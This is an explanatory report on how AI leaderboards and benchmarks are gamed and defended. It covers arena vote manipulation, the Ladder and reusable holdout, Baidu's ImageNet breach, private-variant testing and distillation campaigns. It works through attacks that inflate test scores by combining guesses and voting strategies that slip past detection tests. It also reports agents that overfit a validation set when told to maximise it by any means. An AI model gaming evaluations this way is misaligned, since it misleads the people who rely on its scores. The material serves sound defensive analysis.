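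*Leaderboard Hacking* proposes building this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. The arena would calculate the chance of a win from scores averaged over similar questions and answers, instead of from one score per model. Each additional near-copy would then have less effect. The researchers haven't tested the method on real votes, and comparing every question and answer could take a lot of computation.

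In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) replace the usual rating with one based on a three-player game. They designed it so that redundant data, accidental or deliberate, doesn't bias the ratings.

All methods based on similarity would count people's votes for less when thousands of them ask nearly the same question, even if they ask it because they all need the answer.

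### Who chooses the mix

Fixed weights protect a ranking only if the organiser has a good reason for choosing them. Suppose a Hungarian phone company gives its customers free access to a chatbot, and many of them visit an arena to compare models. Hungarian questions rise from 5% to 30%. If the arena is meant to describe its current users, the model's win rate should rise to 55.5%. If it is meant to describe chatbot users worldwide, a surge in one country should change the win rate very little. The organiser can't decide which group the arena should describe from the votes alone.

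Letting visitors determine the mix of questions is also a choice about how to weight topics. In the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, about 30% of the questions concerned programming and software, which suggests that software developers have more influence than other users. Fixing the weights at last year's shares would preserve that imbalance and ignore new uses of chatbots. AI companies would also have an interest in the weights, because a company whose model is strong in mathematics would benefit from a higher weight for mathematics.

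One option is a tool like the one Jung and colleagues built, which lets readers select topics, set their weights and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten people who had experience of AI, such as engineers and a university lecturer. A school could use it to ignore programming questions and give more weight to history. A campaign that floods one topic would have little effect on readers who give that topic a low weight. However, a company could also search for the weights that put its own model first and advertise that ranking.

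Moondra and colleagues suggest publishing several rankings instead of one. Their five rankings together "covered" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Several rankings can easily meet this standard, since a ranking and its exact reverse could cover most votes even if people had voted at random. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that users fall into five groups with different tastes, but separate rankings for widely used languages could still be useful.

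An organiser who needs a single official ranking can announce and explain the groups and weights in advance, and change them only on fixed dates. Weights based on outside evidence, such as a survey of how people use chatbots, are harder for a campaign to influence than weights based on the arena's own traffic. The organiser can also publish the unweighted ranking next to the official one. In the Hungarian example, readers would see win rates of 55.5% and 46.8% for the same model and could look up which questions caused the difference.

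## What happens when developers take the same test again and again?

A developer who takes the same test many times can raise its score without improving its system. It can test many versions and report only the highest score, which is called best-of-many selection. Adaptive querying, in which earlier scores guide each new version, can inflate the score much further.

### Picking the best of many guesses

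Suppose a hidden test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team with no skill submits random answers. It should get half of them right, but luck will move the score a little. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. If the team submits 400 sets of random answers, the best of them will on average be about three standard errors above the mean, at 51.5%. On new questions it would score 50%.

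Additional submissions add little because the gain from selecting the best one grows with √(ln k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, and ln k rises very slowly. Four times as many guesses would raise the best score only to about 51.7%.

### Combining the guesses

The team can do much better by using all 400 scores. A guess that scored 50.4% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and reversing every answer in a guess that scored 49.6% raises its score to 50.4%. The team therefore reverses every guess that scored below half, takes the majority answer to each question and submits the result as its 401st entry, which scores about 56%.

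The arithmetic also explains how the gain grows. After the reversals, a guess is right on an average share of the questions equal to

1/2 + 0.4/√n,

which is 50.4% here. On any one question, the correct answer therefore leads the vote by an average of

k × 2 × 0.4/√n = 0.8k/√n,

or 3.2 votes out of 400. Chance moves that lead up or down by about √k, or 20 votes. Dividing the average lead by the chance variation gives

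0.8√(k/n),

which is 0.16. A lead of 0.16 standard deviations makes the majority right 56% of the time. The square root appears because the useful signal grows in proportion to the number of guesses, while the noise grows only with its square root. For small values, the gain in score is about 0.32√(k/n).

| Submissions | Best single guess | Combined guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56% |
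| 1,600 | 51.7% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% |

All the scores in the table would fall to 50% on new questions of the same kind. This drop is a form of overfitting to the reused test.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a version of this attack that discards the guesses that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 54.5% here. They proved that its gain also grows with √(k/n). Real developers make many small changes to a system instead of submitting random guesses, but they also keep the ones that raise the score. Some of those changes help only on the questions in the test.

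### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a participant can learn from each score. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and then handles every submission in the same way:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the best score reported so far by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and report it as the new best.
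3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

The 400 random guesses would reveal very little under this rule. Even with no minimum step, only six or seven of them are likely to set a new record, and the team would learn only that the rest fell short. The best score can also rise by a full point at most 100 times between 0% and 100%, which limits how much the organiser can ever reveal.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score is at most about

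(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

apart from a constant factor. The participant may use any strategy and submit as often as it likes. The proof assumes that the test questions are independent random draws from the population of questions the organiser cares about. It also covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission.

The Ladder's guarantee is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions, 400 submissions and the most favourable step, the full formula allows an error of about 16 percentage points, which is more than the six points that combined guesses gain without any protection. The guarantee is still useful because it weakens slowly as submissions increase. With 40,000 submissions, the limit rises only to about 18 points, whereas a team that saw every score could combine its guesses into an entry that scores 94%.

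In practice, the Ladder performs better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 questions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step from the data. The Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck alone, while the scores on a leaderboard that reported every one became strongly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

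A leaderboard needs one Ladder for each team, which works only if each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt also proposed running one Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which doesn't require knowing who owns each account.

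### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a different remedy that adds random noise and spends a budget. It needs two sets of questions from the same source, a public one for practice and a hidden one, which statisticians call a holdout. The organiser sets a threshold, such as three percentage points, and a budget, such as 50, and then follows these steps for each submission:

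1. Compare the submission's scores on the public and hidden sets.
2. If they differ by less than the threshold, report the public score.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with a little random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The organiser also adds noise to the threshold itself, so that a participant can't locate it exactly by trial and error.

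If a system scores 82% on the public questions and 81% on the hidden ones, its developer sees 82% and learns only that the two scores are close. Another system has memorised many public answers and scores 90% on the public set but 82% on the hidden one. Its developer might see 82.3%, and the budget falls from 50 to 49. Random guesses score close to half on both sets, so a team that submitted 400 of them would usually get back only public scores, which it could have computed itself.

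Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of hidden questions required grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. It also grows with the budget, because only submissions that overfit the public set reveal much about the hidden one. Like the Ladder, the method assumes independent draws from one population. The organiser must also be able to score each submission on both sets.

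This guarantee requires even more data than the Ladder's. For 400 submissions, an error below ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of just one, the published formula gives a requirement of about 1.6 million hidden questions. An organiser with 10,000 questions could still use the procedure, but would have to judge how well it worked by experiment rather than from the proof.

If all participants share one budget, anyone can exhaust it by flooding the test with systems that have memorised the public answers, and the test then closes for everyone. Giving each participant a separate budget prevents this, but a participant can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

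### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

The best-known breach of a submission limit happened in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual image recognition contest. Its test had 100,000 images in 1,000 categories, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. In a notice to participants, the organisers (ImageNet (2015)) reported that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit to the test server at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. Teams were allowed two submissions a week, or about 48 in that time.

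The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The organisers said that the result was not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months. They said the extra submissions had let the team pick the best of many similar systems and choose its next research direction by looking at test results.

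Picking the best of many submissions probably can't explain all of Baidu's lead. With 100,000 images and an error rate of 4.58%, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. Through luck alone, the best of 200 equally good systems with unrelated errors would beat their average by about 0.18 points, slightly less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Baidu's systems were very similar and must have made many of the same mistakes, so the best of them would have gained less from luck. This calculation puts no upper limit on what the team could have gained by adapting its research to the test results.

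Baidu apologised and fired Ren Wu, the lead author of its paper. Baidu's own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*. Wu had argued that the limit applied to each person and that the paper had five authors, as quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Five people could have made about 240 submissions in that period, enough to cover the total of roughly 200. But the team made more than 40 submissions in its busiest five days, and even Wu's reading would have allowed five people only ten a week.

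### Twenty-seven private variants

An arena has no fixed hidden questions, but developers can still try several models there and release the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena had distorted its rankings by letting a few favoured companies test many variants and publish only the best score. Using about 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. They counted ten for Google and none for academic laboratories.

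The paper's simulation suggested a large benefit, but the paper gives its size inconsistently: about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The researchers also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and Cohere, which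 led the study, enters its own models on it.

A simple calculation can test both claims. The best of 27 equally good models should score about two standard errors above their average. If each model meets opponents of equal strength, the expected gain from luck depends on the number of votes:

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Expected gain for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
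| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

These results are much closer to LMArena's. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the same method gives a gain of 14 points, or closer to 11 if ties are counted. Luck alone could produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants only if each had fewer than 30 votes. But even 13 points could move a model up four places near the top of the board, where models were about three points apart in early 2026.

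Both sides described the identical copies correctly. A gap of 17 points is ordinary noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A developer that can enter two copies and withdraw the lower-scoring one gains about six points on average from that noise.

LMArena is also right that new votes reduce this advantage, but how fast depends on whether the arena keeps the old ones. If a lucky variant keeps its 3,000 early votes and gains 2,000 new ones, three fifths of its 13-point advantage, or about 8 points, remains. After 27,000 new votes, about 1 point remains. If the arena discards the early votes, the advantage disappears at once, as Hays and colleagues noted in their work on cloned entries.

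Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. If the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes, the top scorer should be about 24 points above the average. Roughly 7 of those points are luck and will fade as new votes come in, while the other 17 reflect a real preference among Arena's visitors. LMArena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are finding the model that best suits Arena rather than the one that is best in general.

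Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from the site saying Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder. Many new votes for the customised version would have confirmed its high score but given the public little information about the model they could download.

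Private testing also gives developers data for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model to judge the answers, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the live site. The result does suggest that training on Arena data can tailor a model to the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

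### Why long-used tests have held up

Heavily used tests seem to have remained useful, although the mathematics suggests they should have become worthless years ago. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) said that Kaggle's contests frequently revealed significant overfitting, citing the company's blog and user forums. A later, more systematic study, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), compared scores on the reused test with scores on fresh data in about a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

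Researchers also built new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image test, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the ranking of the ImageNet models barely changed. It should have changed more if some teams had gained much more than others from reusing the test.

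There are several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that because competing systems tend to make the same mistakes, luck on a particular set of questions raises or lowers all their scores together. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 categories, so knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

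Another explanation is that good methods are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that develop machine learning models on their own. One agent tried many approaches to a task and saw its score on a validation set, which stood in for the hidden test. A second agent then received only the training data and a description of the best approach in at most 32 tokens. Across eight datasets, the second agent largely matched the first one's results. A description that short can't carry much information about the quirks of particular test questions.

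Bertran and colleagues also told some agents only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores, so a Ladder-style leaderboard may put honest participants at very little disadvantage. However, the agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

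All this evidence concerns people and agents who were mostly trying to build better systems, so it doesn't show that a test can withstand someone trying to exploit it. Searches for better systems sometimes go wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit the test. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for the best training settings. About 40% of the searches showed at least some overtuning, which means choosing settings that look better in the search but do worse on new data.

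### Language-model leaderboards with many scores

Leaderboards for language models often report a separate score for each task, such as mathematics, translation and coding, instead of a single total. Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection. A submission that sets no overall record can still be the best for someone who cares mainly about translation, so many more submissions can earn a new score. Each new score reveals something about the hidden answers.

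When the number of tasks is fixed, the number of questions a test needs for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. But if the number of tasks also grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, even under the best possible reporting rule, so four times as many submissions require about twice as many questions.

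Allouah and Duchi studied the problem using saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each simulated submission sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. The attacker then combined the most promising submissions by majority vote, much as in the example with 400 guesses. The table shows how often the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions set aside for checking.

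| Benchmark | Leaderboard reports new overall records | Leaderboard reports task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

With task scores, the leaderboard still withheld any submission that an earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. None of the final submissions ranked first on the questions set aside.

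The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than most leaderboards would accept from one team. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their results also support the Ladder's minimum step. When they required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores. Larger steps reduced the rate further, though they can hide real progress.

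### Budgets, rounding, final tests and disclosure

A submission budget is the easiest protection to explain, but it has to be small to prevent the worst case. On the test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a team could gain a full percentage point by combining about ten random submissions. With two submissions a week for a year, it could gain about three points. A team with 30 accounts, as Baidu had, could make 3,120 submissions at that rate and reach about 67% accuracy with no skill. Budgets for developers therefore depend on knowing who controls each account, just as limits on voters do.

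Rounding scores helps less than one might expect. Blum and Hardt showed that Kaggle's rounding at the time, to five decimal places, was far too fine to stop their attack. In the example, even rounding to whole percentages wouldn't stop it. About 127 of the 400 random guesses would receive a score other than 50%, and combining only those would give about 57%. This is slightly better than the original method because weak guesses no longer dilute the vote. Rounding to the nearest two points would cut the result to 54%. Rounding to the nearest five would stop the attack, but systems that score 78% and 82% would both appear as 80%.

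Scoring final entries on an unseen set of questions protects the result that matters most. Kaggle ranks participants during a contest on one part of the test data and decides the winners on another part that has produced no earlier scores. The entry that scored 56% by combining guesses would score about 50% on that second part. The public ranking can still mislead people until the contest ends. Splitting 10,000 questions in half also raises the standard error on each half from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The organiser should let each team choose only one or two final entries, or the team can again pick the luckiest of many. Once the final scores are public, the next contest needs new questions.

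In an arena, new votes can serve as the final unseen test set. Arena's policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several variants before release, but Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's 2025 plan was narrower, applying only to developers who had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Arena shares the results of private tests only with the developer. Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently, including those of variants the developer never releases. Readers could then judge how much of a high score was luck. If a model scores 1413 and its 26 other variants are spread evenly around 1400 with a standard error of 6.3, its 13-point lead over their average is about what chance would produce. Developers may object that publishing every test would reveal unfinished work, though an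 arena could give the variants neutral labels.

Singh and colleagues also recommend limiting each developer to about three private variants at a time. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three equally good variants gains about 5 points from luck, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But a developer could still gain 13 points by testing nine groups of three in succession, unless the arena also published the scores of withdrawn variants.

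## How can an organiser tell a coordinated campaign from genuine popularity?

An organiser can rarely tell from a single signal. Bursts of votes, repeated questions, shared networks and one-sided voting can all point to a campaign, but honest users produce the same patterns. Combining signals helps, but when campaigners are a tiny minority, even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest users than campaigners.

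### Signals and their innocent causes

A burst of votes is the easiest signal to see, but it can have innocent causes. Chatbot Arena's traffic jumped whenever the site added a model, and a news story about a chatbot could have the same effect. A campaign can also avoid a burst by spreading its votes over several weeks, since the order of votes doesn't affect Bradley–Terry scores. The timing of each account's votes is more informative, because forty accounts that each vote every 20 seconds through the night are probably running a script.

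Near-identical questions may come from a list that campaigners share. They may also come from a teacher who asks 30 students to try the same prompt, or from a puzzle that spreads online, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

Accounts that share an internet address, a device or a payment card may belong to one person. But a university or mobile phone company can put thousands of users behind a few addresses. The four testers in the 2023 audit on Russian disinformation worked from one list of questions on one university network. They might have triggered checks for bursts, repeated questions and shared addresses.

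The most direct signal is a voter whose choices always help one model. *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests checking for this even in battles that don't include that model, where honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. An enthusiast who recognises a favourite model's style could fail this check, as could someone who prefers short answers.

Chance can also produce a one-sided record. If each honest vote has a 50% chance of helping a given model, ten votes will all help it about once in 1,000 times. On a board with 300 models, an honest voter's first ten votes will therefore all help at least one model fairly often. Twenty votes would make such a coincidence very unlikely, but few people cast that many. The 1.67 million votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 votes each.

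### Testing one voter at a time

Statistical tests can measure how unusual a person's votes are. Chiang and colleagues built an early one for Chatbot Arena that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If 9 of 99 earlier visitors made the same choice, the vote gets a value of (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.1. The test combines a user's values and checks the total at five random points in the first 100 votes, so that users can't time their behaviour around the checks. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 suspicious users the researchers had picked by hand, and 1 of 25 normal users. The suspicious users it missed behaved oddly only some of the time.

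*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a related test:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all the votes one user has cast. The result, L, is the likelihood that an ordinary user would vote in exactly this way.
3. Compute T = −2 ln L. Unusual votes make L smaller and T larger.
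4. Simulate many ordinary users with the same number of votes, and compute T for each.
5. Find the share of simulated users whose T is at least as high as the real user's. This share is the p-value. Flag the user if it is below 0.01.

Suppose someone votes in 20 battles, and in each one 80% of ordinary users prefer the stronger model. A vote for the stronger model adds −2 ln 0.8, or about 0.45, to T, and a vote for the weaker one adds about 3.2. An ordinary user chooses the weaker model four times on average, which gives a T of 20. A user who picks at random might choose it ten times, for a T of about 37. Only about 0.3% of simulated users would score that high, so the organiser would flag the random voter.

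The test needs enough votes from each voter. It flags a random voter who casts three votes in such battles only if all three go to the weaker model, which happens one time in eight.

In theory, the test flags at most 1% of ordinary users. The real figure could be higher, because the test assumes that each vote is independent and that ordinary users share the same preferences. Someone who likes terse answers, or who writes in a language that few other visitors use, may repeatedly vote differently from the average user.

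### Voters who copy the ranking

A hostile voter can evade this test by using the public leaderboard. They always vote for the model they are promoting, and in battles without it they vote as the published scores suggest an ordinary person would. Because the promoted model appears in few battles, nearly all of their votes look normal.

A crude copier who always picks the higher-ranked model would have a T of only 8.9 in the 20-battle example. The test flags only high values, so it would not catch this copier. An organiser could also check for suspiciously low values, since an ordinary user would pick the stronger model 50 times in a row only about once in 70,000 tries. But a careful copier would pass this check by voting for the weaker model as often as the scores imply.

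The researchers' answer is to publish slightly altered scores and keep the true ones private. Ordinary visitors vote on the answers they see, so their votes still follow the true scores on average, while a copier's votes follow the altered ones. The organiser can then compute a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(these votes from a copier) / P(these votes from an ordinary user).

A high ratio points to a copier. If the organiser knows both sets of probabilities, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more copiers.

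Suppose model A is really 20 points ahead of model B, but the altered leaderboard puts A 20 points behind. Each vote for B multiplies the ratio by 1.12. Someone who always follows the published order would reach a ratio of 100 after 40 votes on pairs like this one. A careful copier, who would also vote for A nearly half the time, would need about 700 votes on average.

The researchers found that adding more noise to the scores improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks. The table below, calculated with the Elo formula, shows how severe this trade-off can be when the organiser adds random noise to each model's score. The middle columns give the chance that two models appear in the wrong order, and the last column gives the average number of votes on evenly matched pairs before a careful copier reaches a ratio of 100.

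| Standard deviation of the noise | Wrong order, true gap 3 points | Wrong order, true gap 56 points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 34% | almost 0% | 22,000 |
| 20 points | 46% | 2% | 1,400 |
| 50 points | 48% | 21% | 240 |

The two gaps are between neighbours near the top of Arena and between first and twentieth place in early 2026. Even the smallest amount of noise would therefore put about a third of neighbouring models in the wrong order, while barely helping the organiser catch a careful copier. The largest amount would let the organiser catch one after 240 votes, but would often place the twentieth-ranked model above the first.

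Altering scores also conflicts with publishing the votes behind them. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. A campaigner could use those votes to calculate the true scores. Altered scores could also make prediction markets pay the wrong people.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an arena has 100,000 honest users and 200 hostile accounts. A test flags 1% of the honest users and 90% of the hostile accounts.

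| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Hostile | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Total | 100,200 | | 1,180 |

Although the test rarely flags an honest user, only 180 of its 1,180 flags (15%) are correct, because honest users outnumber hostile accounts 500 to 1.

The same problem affects the interpretation of the early Chatbot Arena test. Of its 14 flags, 13 were right, which Chiang and colleagues summarised as a true positive rate of 90%. But half the users in their sample were suspicious. With 200 hostile accounts among 100,000 honest users, the same test would produce about 4,000 false flags and 104 true ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single false alarm among 25 people.

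A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more hostile accounts. Flagging only accounts that also fail a second test can help more. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only 10 honest users and 162 hostile accounts will fail both, so 94% of flagged accounts will be hostile. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, honest students doing a class exercise together may fail both a test for repeated questions and a test for shared addresses.

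Flagging looks more accurate when measured by votes instead of accounts. If hostile accounts cast an average of 50 votes each and flagged honest users cast 3.5, the flagged accounts hold 9,000 hostile votes and 3,500 honest ones. Removing all the flagged accounts would discard few honest votes, but it would still treat 1,000 honest users as cheats.

### Linking accounts

A campaign can defeat tests of individual voters by giving each account only a few votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* acknowledges that strategic voting is hard to detect when a group shares the work, or when each person manipulates only some votes. The organiser then has to look for links between accounts.

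Security researchers developed one way to detect coordinated queries to image classifiers, AI systems that label pictures. People trying to fool a classifier often send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A defender can store a compact fingerprint of each picture and search for close matches, even if they arrive from different accounts. A similar method works for text. The organiser converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups questions with similar numbers. Accounts that repeatedly appear in the same groups, and also share addresses or act at the same times, deserve a closer look.

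Coincidences are a bigger problem when comparing pairs of accounts than when testing accounts individually. 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion possible pairs. If one in a million unrelated pairs matches by chance, the search will still produce about 5,000 false links.

The best-documented recent cases come from distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but a competitor can also flood a model with queries to distil it without permission. The aim is to copy the model rather than change an evaluation, but detecting the flood is a similar problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges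 to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts through identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Many of the prompts in these campaigns looked harmless on their own. A typical one, which instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst, became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account. In another case, a reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

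In September, Anthropic described a much larger case, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The operators put the same instruction in every request, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table compares this campaign with two others from the same article.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
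|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot | About 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts would stand out by volume alone, and its fixed instruction would make them easy to link. Moonshot's accounts each sent only about six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might. Anthropic says these requests came from Moonshot's own customers, whom Moonshot had secretly connected to Claude. If so, the questions were as varied as those of any real users, and a search for near-identical questions would probably have missed this campaign.

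These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company competes with those it accuses. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Such links would also be harder to establish for an arena than they were for Anthropic, because an arena's visitors don't pay and so leave no payment details.

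Even strong evidence that accounts are linked may not show who controls them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that a cyberattack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, because AI lets one person run operations that once took a skilled team. A large, polished voting campaign might therefore come from a company, a gambler or a single fan.

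### What to do with flagged votes

An organiser can delete flagged votes, hold them for review, give them less weight, or publish the result both with and without them. Suppose a model has 2,600 wins and 2,400 losses against equally strong opponents, and the organiser has flagged 500 of these votes, 450 of which favour the model. The model's win rate is 52% with the flagged votes and about 48% without them.

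| Treatment of the flagged votes | Wins | Losses | Lead over opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them fully | 2,600 | 2,400 | 14 points |
| Count each as half a vote | 2,375 | 2,375 | 0 points |
| Leave them out | 2,150 | 2,350 | −15 points |

The choice changes the score by 29 points, or about ten places near the top of the board.

Deleting suspect votes removes the most hostile influence, but it also discards honest votes from people with unusual tastes. It can make a ranking look more certain than it is, because the remaining votes agree with each other more. Organisers should also avoid penalising the model that the suspect votes favour, because a rival could cast obviously fake votes for that model to get it removed.

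Holding votes for review is better when people will act on the result immediately. Kalshi, for example, doesn't change a payout if Arena later corrects its leaderboard. But review delays the score, and the delay would be longest during a popular launch, when honest traffic looks most like a flood and readers most want a score.

An organiser could give flagged votes less weight instead of deleting them, but the weight is hard to choose. In the base-rate example, a flagged account has an 85% chance of being honest. If the organiser gave flagged votes a weight of 0.85, the 180 detected hostile accounts would keep 85% of their influence. A much lower weight would affect honest users almost as much as deletion.

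The organiser could also give less weight to repeated questions, whoever asks them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attackers who need a new question for every action would spend about $2.20 per question to learn how different models answer it. Giving repeated questions less weight wouldn't stop an attacker who can recognise a model by a hidden mark in its text.

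Publishing the result both with and without the flagged votes lets readers see how much depends on them. The model's rank is uncertain if it leads by 14 points with those votes and trails by 15 without them, but the flags hardly matter if both results agree. The organiser still has to choose one result as the official ranking. Publishing which votes it flagged would also help campaigners learn what to avoid, so it could publish only the two totals at first and release the list of flagged votes months later.

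Companies that sell access to their models can respond in stages. Anthropic bans some accounts, sets tighter limits for users who keep trying, and since September 24, 2026 has charged for some blocked requests, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

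Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. It also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That would still allow nearly 1,000 mistakes in every million legitimate requests. CNN Chile notes other drawbacks, including lost revenue and developers having to update their software. Anthropic said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, so their success may not last.

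### Privacy and appeals

Linking accounts requires information that many users would prefer to keep private, such as their addresses, devices and all their questions to the arena, some of which are about medical problems. The methods that connect hostile accounts can also identify the person behind an honest one. After Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* repeated one social media user's objection that the company seemed able to identify its users fairly easily.

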